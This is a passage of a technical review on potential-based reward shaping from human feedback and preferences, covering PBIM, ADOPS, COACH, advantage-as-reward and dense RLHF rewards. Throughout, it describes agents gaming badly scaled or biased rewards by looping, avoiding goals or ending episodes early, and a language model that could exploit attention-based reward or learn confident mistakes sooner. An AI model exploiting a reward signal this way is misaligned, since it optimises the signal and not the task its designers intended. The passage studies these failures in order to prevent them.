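One advantage of PBIM and GRM for live feedback is that the signal may depend on the whole history of training, so a person can change their mind. DPBA, by contrast, has to learn a potential from advice that stays consistent. But Forbes and colleagues require that the signal given at one step not depend on later actions. A button press meets this condition if the program applies it on arrival. If the program assigns the press to an action half a second earlier, as TAMER does, the press may also reflect actions the agent took in between.

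Both methods discard the signal on the last step, so praise for reaching the goal has no effect. PBIM also requires the episode to end, because it never cancels the earlier signals if the agent loops forever. The deduction needed to cancel a signal grows with the number of steps left in the episode. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a signal of 1 takes a deduction of about 23,000 if the episode ends 1,000 steps later.

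Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on a small grid where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The added signal was a bonus for visiting rarely visited squares. At one setting, the agent hardly ever reached the goal without a bonus. It took 62 steps on average with the plain bonus and 38 under GRM with a ten-step delay. Under PBIM it took 51 steps when the program first subtracted the average bonus from each signal, but it failed without that subtraction. A mostly positive signal leads to a large penalty at the end, so the agent learns that ending an episode is bad. The same could easily happen with human trainers, who mostly give praise.

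### Changing only the signals that mislead

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that policy invariance does not require taking back all the added reward. Their method, ADOPS, lets good actions keep some of it. It uses separate critics for the environment reward and the added reward. If an action is worse than the policy's average on environment reward alone, ADOPS lowers the added reward just enough to keep the action below average when both rewards are counted. If the action is at least average on environment reward, ADOPS raises the added reward if necessary to keep the combined total from falling below average.

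In the door example, the person's signals make going back worth about 0.02 more in total than leaving, although leaving is better for the task. ADOPS lowers the signal for going back by slightly more than 0.02 and doesn't change the praise for leaving.

This requires the critic to already assign leaving a higher task value, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Early in training, the critic may give every action the same task value, so ADOPS treats all of them as good enough and raises the reward for any action the person criticised. A variant called ADOPES avoids this by starting with no correction and phasing it in during training.

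The researchers tested these methods on the full game of Montezuma's Revenge, with a bonus for unfamiliar screens. PBIM earned no reward from the game, though they ran each version only once. GRM did significantly worse than the plain bonus. PIES started well, but its score dropped as the bonus faded out halfway through training and never recovered. ADOPES was the only method significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each).

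The PIES result also matters for human advice because the agent may be unable to find any task reward once the advice has faded out, even though fading it out preserves the task's best policy in theory. However, an exploration bonus is a different kind of signal from a person's judgement, and neither study by Forbes and colleagues used human feedback.

### The scale of human scores

People's ratings have no natural zero or unit. Suppose someone rates states from 1 to 5 and a designer uses the ratings as potentials in a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Entering the goal from a state rated 4 then gives a shaped reward of 1 − 4 = −3. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the agent at first learns to avoid the goal.

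Müller and Kudenko derived limits that prevent this. If the Q-values start at 0, every potential should lie between the reward for an ordinary step and the reward at the goal, here between 0 and 1. Dividing the ratings by 6 would bring the potentials into this range. The step into the goal from a state rated 4 would then earn about +0.33.

Rescaling can't correct a mismatch between the task's ordinary rewards and the initial Q-values, but shifting the potential can. To add b to the reward for every ordinary step, the designer subtracts b/(1 − γ) from every potential except those of final states. Müller and Kudenko recommend

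b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where Q₀ is the initial Q-value and r is the reward for an ordinary step.

They tested shifts with deep Q-networks and potentials they wrote themselves. In mountain car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the potential was the car's speed, the formula gives a shift b of about 1. That value produced the best policies, and the only other value that worked reliably was 0. In pole balancing, where each step gives a reward of 1, values of 0 or below helped, but the agent performed very poorly with every positive value they tried.

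This kind of shift also rewards bad endings, as in the trapdoor example. With b = 1 and γ = 0.95, any ending brings an extra reward of 20. On a grid where each step had a reward of −1, in some runs the agent learned to return to wherever the time limit had previously stopped it, instead of looking for the goal.

If someone rates every state one point higher, the shaping reward falls by only 0.01 on each ordinary step at γ = 0.99, but by a whole point on the final step. The designer could correct for this generosity by subtracting the person's average rating, but that average keeps changing during live teaching. Müller and Kudenko warn that changing a potential partway through training can leave the existing Q-values too high or too low for the new potential to be useful, and they leave this problem for future work.

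### Models as advisers

In some recent work, a model rather than a person supplies the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that interprets images, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses feedback from a language model. The second paper's pilot experiment left out the shaping to save computing time, so it provides no evidence about how the shaping affects learning speed.

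Human guidance can also bypass the reward, as in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), where it biases which actions the agent explores. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) points out that most deep interactive methods apply advice only to the current state and then discard it. A potential stored in a neural network would keep the advice and extend it to similar states, along with any mistakes in it.

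## Human approval read as advantage, 2017 to 2026

Many methods for turning feedback into shaping assume that a person who approves of a move will approve of it every time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and found that people tended to praise a move if they had seen the learner do worse before, and to punish the same move if they had seen the learner do as well or better.

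### One move, three histories

Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every move, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50.

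The dogs followed a script. In the first two episodes, each dog behaved according to its label, but in the third they all took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback for the first move of that episode.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The feedback for previously bad dogs differed from that for each other group (p < 0.01). The evidence that it was positive on average is weaker, because the test was one-sided and gave p < 0.05, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.09. Fatigue could explain why trainers praise less over time, but not why the sign of their feedback depends on what the dog did before.

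MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where π is the agent's current policy and V^π(s) is the value of following it from s. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of +1. If the agent nearly always takes the best one, V is about 3 and the middle action has an advantage of −1. A trainer who reports advantages therefore praises an improvement at first and objects to the same action later. Praise for the best action also fades, from 2 to 0, as the agent comes to choose it reliably.

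The experiment fits this account only roughly. When an alright dog takes its usual detour, the move has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it. If they had compared the move with the best possible policy, they would have punished the previously bad dogs too. They may have judged the detour partly against the dog's habits and partly against the best route.

### A trainer in place of the critic

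The critic's error in an actor-critic is an estimate of the advantage of the action just taken. If a person's feedback already resembles an advantage, the program doesn't need a critic. This is the idea behind COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. When the person gives feedback f on action a in state s, the program changes the policy's weights θ by

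Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here α is the learning rate, and moving the weights in the direction ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps frequent actions from being favored just because the agent updates them more often. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

This update can still work when a trainer is generous, because it follows the correct gradient on average as long as the feedback equals Q^π(s, a) minus an amount that depends only on the state. On the path with squares S and M and a door, suppose a person gives +1 for leaving by the door and +0.5 for going back from M to S. An agent that adds these up as reward can collect more by looping than by leaving. If COACH credits each signal only to the action the person was judging, it makes leaving more likely on average because leaving earns the higher feedback.

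The full algorithm uses eligibility traces, so feedback also affects earlier actions. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show that if the trace never decays, the average update of their variant, E-COACH, is the same as that of REINFORCE with the person's feedback as its reward. If the feedback is the exact advantage, later feedback averages zero under the current policy and only adds noise. But constant praise does not average zero, so with a long trace the agent can again learn to prolong an episode.

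Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH ignores the discount factor when it weights its updates. In their five-state example, one route is worth about 14 without discounting and the other about 10, but the second is better whenever γ is below 0.6. Even then, COACH would choose the first. E-COACH corrects this by multiplying each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began.

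They prove convergence for three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward, an exact advantage, and a signal of 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other. The proof for the last kind assumes the task never ends, so it does not apply to the path with the door. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once earns 1, while going back, returning and then leaving earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The agent earns more by making a mistake first, even though the person has labelled every action correctly.

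MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a wheeled robot that chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer, who co-wrote the paper, used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The +4 signal had a trace that took almost four minutes to halve, so it reinforced nearly everything the robot had done in the session. The trainer gave this signal after using the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder.

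TAMER, which predicts a person's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction, learned only the three simpler behaviours. It also forgot some of its earlier training. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many quick rewards, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. This was less approval than TAMER had predicted for staying, so it lowered that prediction and the robot drove forward. COACH would have made staying more likely after the same reward.

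In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to deep networks. Their agent learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw screen images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. They first trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct images without feedback, then let the trainer's feedback change only the remaining layers. Although the theory calls for random choices, the agent always took its most probable action because trainers found random mixtures of actions hard to judge.

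### The potential inside an advantage

An advantage is also a shaped reward. Take the potential to be the value of each state under the current policy, Φ(s) = V^π(s). The average of environment reward plus shaping is then

E[r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)] = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = A^π(s, a).

If π is the optimal policy, then Φ is the optimal value function V\*, which is the ideal potential in the 1999 paper, and the result is the optimal advantage A\*. The potential is zero at the end of an episode because no reward follows.

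Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give a short proof that an agent can use A\* as its reward without changing the optimal policies. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. No sequence of actions, including a loop, can therefore earn more than 0, and an agent that always takes a best action earns exactly 0. This holds for any discount factor the agent uses. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, because the action with the largest immediate reward is optimal.

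The table applies this to the path with the door, using an environment reward of 1 for leaving and γ = 0.9. The last column adds the same small error to every optimal advantage.

| | Advantage, agent that always goes back | Advantage, agent that always leaves (A\*) | A\* plus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| M to S | 0 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| M to door | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Leaving at once, from M | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
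| Looping for ever, from M | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

The first two columns also show why praise fades. As the agent learns to leave, the value of M rises from 0 to 1, and this higher potential cancels the reward at the door.

In the last column, leaving still has a higher immediate reward than going back, 0.15 against −0.04. An agent that compares only immediate rewards therefore leaves, but one that adds up future rewards loops, because looping adds up to 0.5 and leaving to only 0.15. The error is a uniform bonus, the same kind that kept agents from finishing Knox and Stone's maze. Here looping becomes better than leaving once the error exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

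If the advantages are too low instead, ending the episode becomes too attractive. Without discounting, suppose the goal is 20 steps away, a pit ends the episode at an advantage of −1.5, and every advantage is too low by 0.1. Walking to the goal then gives a return of −2, which is worse than the −1.6 from stepping into the pit.

When feedback follows the agent's changing policy, a trainer who reports A^π uses the agent's current values for both states in a step. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials instead requires the earlier state's value to be the one stored when the agent arrived there, so the shaping terms no longer cancel exactly if the agent improves between two steps. Shah and colleagues could not prove that Q-learning converges with advantage feedback, because the reward and the policy keep changing each other, though it appeared to converge in their 10 × 10 grid.

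### Advantage feedback beside a task reward

When the task already has an environment reward, an exact report of A\* would be safe to add to it directly. On average,

r + A\*(s, a) = E[2r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)],

which is twice the environment reward plus potential-based shaping. Doubling all environment rewards doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does the shaping. A trainer who reported exact optimal advantages would therefore already be giving potential-based advice, and nobody would have to convert it.

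The environment reward also gives some protection against errors. On the path with the door, a uniform error in the feedback now has to exceed about 0.22 before looping becomes worthwhile, twice as much as before. But that is still small compared with the errors people make. Trainers in the dog experiments regularly gave positive feedback for correct moves, where the optimal advantage is zero. The identity explains why fading praise is less dangerous than constant praise, but it doesn't make it safe to add live button presses to the reward.

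MacGlashan and colleagues expected that COACH could be adapted to learn from environment reward and human feedback together, but did not test this. A designer who combined the two would still have to decide how to end the person's influence, because feedback that keeps changing the policy directly can keep it away from the task's optimum.

### When comparisons define the task

In many current systems, human judgement is the only source of reward. People compare two short clips of behaviour, or two answers from a language model, and a program fits a function to their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what that function represents.

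Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward, called its partial return. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is how much a clip loses compared with optimal behaviour. A clip's regret equals the negative sum of its optimal advantages. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, but one clip is optimal and the other has a regret of 4. Under the partial-return model, people would choose each clip half the time. Under the regret model, the probability of choosing a clip is a logistic function of the difference in regret, so people would choose the optimal clip about 98% of the time.

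If people do judge by regret, the standard fitting procedure learns an estimate of A\*, which the designer mistakenly uses as a reward. This is harmless if the estimate is exact. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the estimate's zero point, because adding a constant to every step changes both clips' totals equally. The estimate can therefore fit all the comparisons perfectly and still contain the uniform error that gives the agent more reward for looping or for ending the episode.

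Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on 90 small grids, using a program to generate comparisons from the regret model. They compared an agent that took the action with the highest estimated advantage with one that used the same estimates as reward and planned ahead. The two performed differently in only 75 tests. In 73 of these, the best loop's total reward predicted which agent did better. If any loop had a positive total, the planning agent never finished, which hurt it when finishing was optimal. If every loop had a negative total, the planning agent always finished, which hurt it when the best policy was to continue forever. In the other two tests, both agents were nearly optimal.

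One remedy is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates in that state, so that the best action earns zero. Both agents then performed identically on all 90 grids. Knox and colleagues advise against the subtraction in practice, because it could change the optimal policy if people had actually judged by partial return.

The paper's preferred method is to extend some of the compared clips past the end of an episode, where the agent stays in an end state and earns zero on every further step. Adding a constant to ordinary steps then changes the comparison between a clip in which the episode ends and one in which it doesn't, so the data contain some information about where zero lies. On 30 larger grids, this moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

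When the estimates were good, Q-learning learned faster with them as a shaped reward than with the task's true reward. Choosing the action with the highest estimate was still simpler and needed no further learning.

These tests show what would follow if people judged by regret, but they had no human participants. Knox and colleagues rely on *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) for evidence that people do judge this way. In that paper, the regret model described a set of human comparisons better than the partial return model did. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to know or estimate the advantage, and proposes a model between regret and partial return that requires less knowledge.

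### Teaching people to judge by shaped reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to make the comparisons an algorithm expects. The task was to drive a delivery vehicle across a grid where each move had a known outcome. In such a task, without discounting, a clip's regret is the negative of

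(rewards in the clip) + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state).

This expression is the clip's total reward after shaping with Φ = V\*. The study therefore compared people who judged clips by raw reward with people who judged them by potential-based reward, although it did not describe the comparison that way.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed 39 people each clip's partial return, 43 people its regret and 42 people neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but both kinds of information moved people's choices towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01). Reward functions learned from the regret group, using the regret model, led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the group that saw no numbers. But calculating the numbers required the true reward, and a designer who already had that would not need to ask people.

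A more practical experiment taught people to calculate either partial return or regret themselves, with ten people in each group. Both groups followed the model they had learned. The reward functions learned from the regret group again did better than the control group's, while those from the partial-return group did comparatively poorly. In a different grid world with different rewards, people trained on partial return kept using it, but those trained on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group had to learn a harder calculation as well as a new task.

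People thus seem able to judge by shaped reward after training, but they find it demanding. All the pairs in this study began in the same state. This matters because, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves, potential-based shaping in endless tasks preserves every preference between ways of behaving only if they share a distribution of starting states. Otherwise, the term −Φ(s₀) differs between them and can reverse the preference.

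### Spreading one score over many words

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models to give answers that people prefer. A reward model learns from human comparisons to give each finished answer a single score, and the language model then learns from that score. Knox and colleagues point out that if people compare whole replies by regret, the score estimates the reply's advantage within the conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is then correct, and designers no longer need the usual unexplained assumption that later turns don't matter.

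The language model receives the reward model's score only at the last token of a reply. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) spread the score over all the tokens. They use the attention weights from the reward model's last layer, which determine how strongly each token contributes to the network's internal summary of the text. They scale these weights to add up to 1 and give each token that fraction of the score. For a score of 6 and three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the tokens receive 3, 1.2 and 1.8.

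They argue that this is potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and a potential equal to the score times the sum of the attention weights so far. In the example, the potential is 3 after the first token, 4.2 after the second and 6 after the third. But this potential does not return to zero at the end. If the program adds the spread-out rewards to the original final score, as their first formula does, the answer gets a total reward of 12 instead of 6. Doubling every score keeps the answers in the same order but halves the relative weight of the penalty that usually keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

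The paper's second formula fixes this by mixing the two rewards, with a weight of β on the spread-out score and 1 − β on the final one. This gives the same rewards as multiplying the potential by β and setting it to zero at the end. With β = 1, for example, the last token's reward is the score of 6 minus the potential of 4.2, or 1.8. The paper states its guarantee only for β below 1, but this calculation shows that β = 1 is safe too.

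The potential is unusual because the program can calculate it only from the finished answer. This does no harm without discounting, since each answer's rewards still add up to its score. With a discount factor γ below 1, a model could increase its return by writing good answers whose attention weights fall on early tokens.

Chan and colleagues compared this method with using the ordinary final score and with dividing that score equally among all tokens. The table shows average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

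| Task | Attention shares | Final score only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

The method clearly helped in two of the three tasks. In dialogue, dividing the reward equally among the words produced more than four-fifths of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from rewarding the model earlier rather than from knowing which words mattered. A language model acting as judge chose the dialogue answers of the model trained with attention shares over those of the model trained on the final score 69% of the time.

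Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, object that attention weights were never meant to measure credit and can't be negative, so a bad phrase in a well-scored answer still earns reward. They instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The program blanks out different parts of the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and credits each part with its average contribution to the score. These contributions add up to the original score, so the ranking of answers stays the same. They report faster learning and higher final scores in sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following than with attention weights or the usual single score at the end of the answer.

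In both methods, policy invariance preserves the reward model's ranking, whether or not people would agree with it. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident mistakes, spreading its score helps the language model learn to make them sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better optimisation could worsen this problem, though they did not see it in their experiments. A separate task reward can eventually correct for bad advice from people, but here the only reward comes from people's comparisons, so nothing in the training can correct its errors.

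Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tries to improve the score while preserving the best policy. A small network learns from preference data to add a correction to each answer's score, and an extra training term pushes the correction towards potential-based form. In that form, with γ = 1, the correction for a whole answer adds up to the potential of the finished text minus that of the prompt. If the finished text always has a potential of zero, every answer to a prompt receives the same correction, so it can't help the model choose between them. If the potential varies between answers, the correction can change which answer is best.

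Chu's results therefore can't come from policy-invariant shaping. Adding the correction raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%. The correction network was trained to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so it probably worked as a second reward model that improved on the first.
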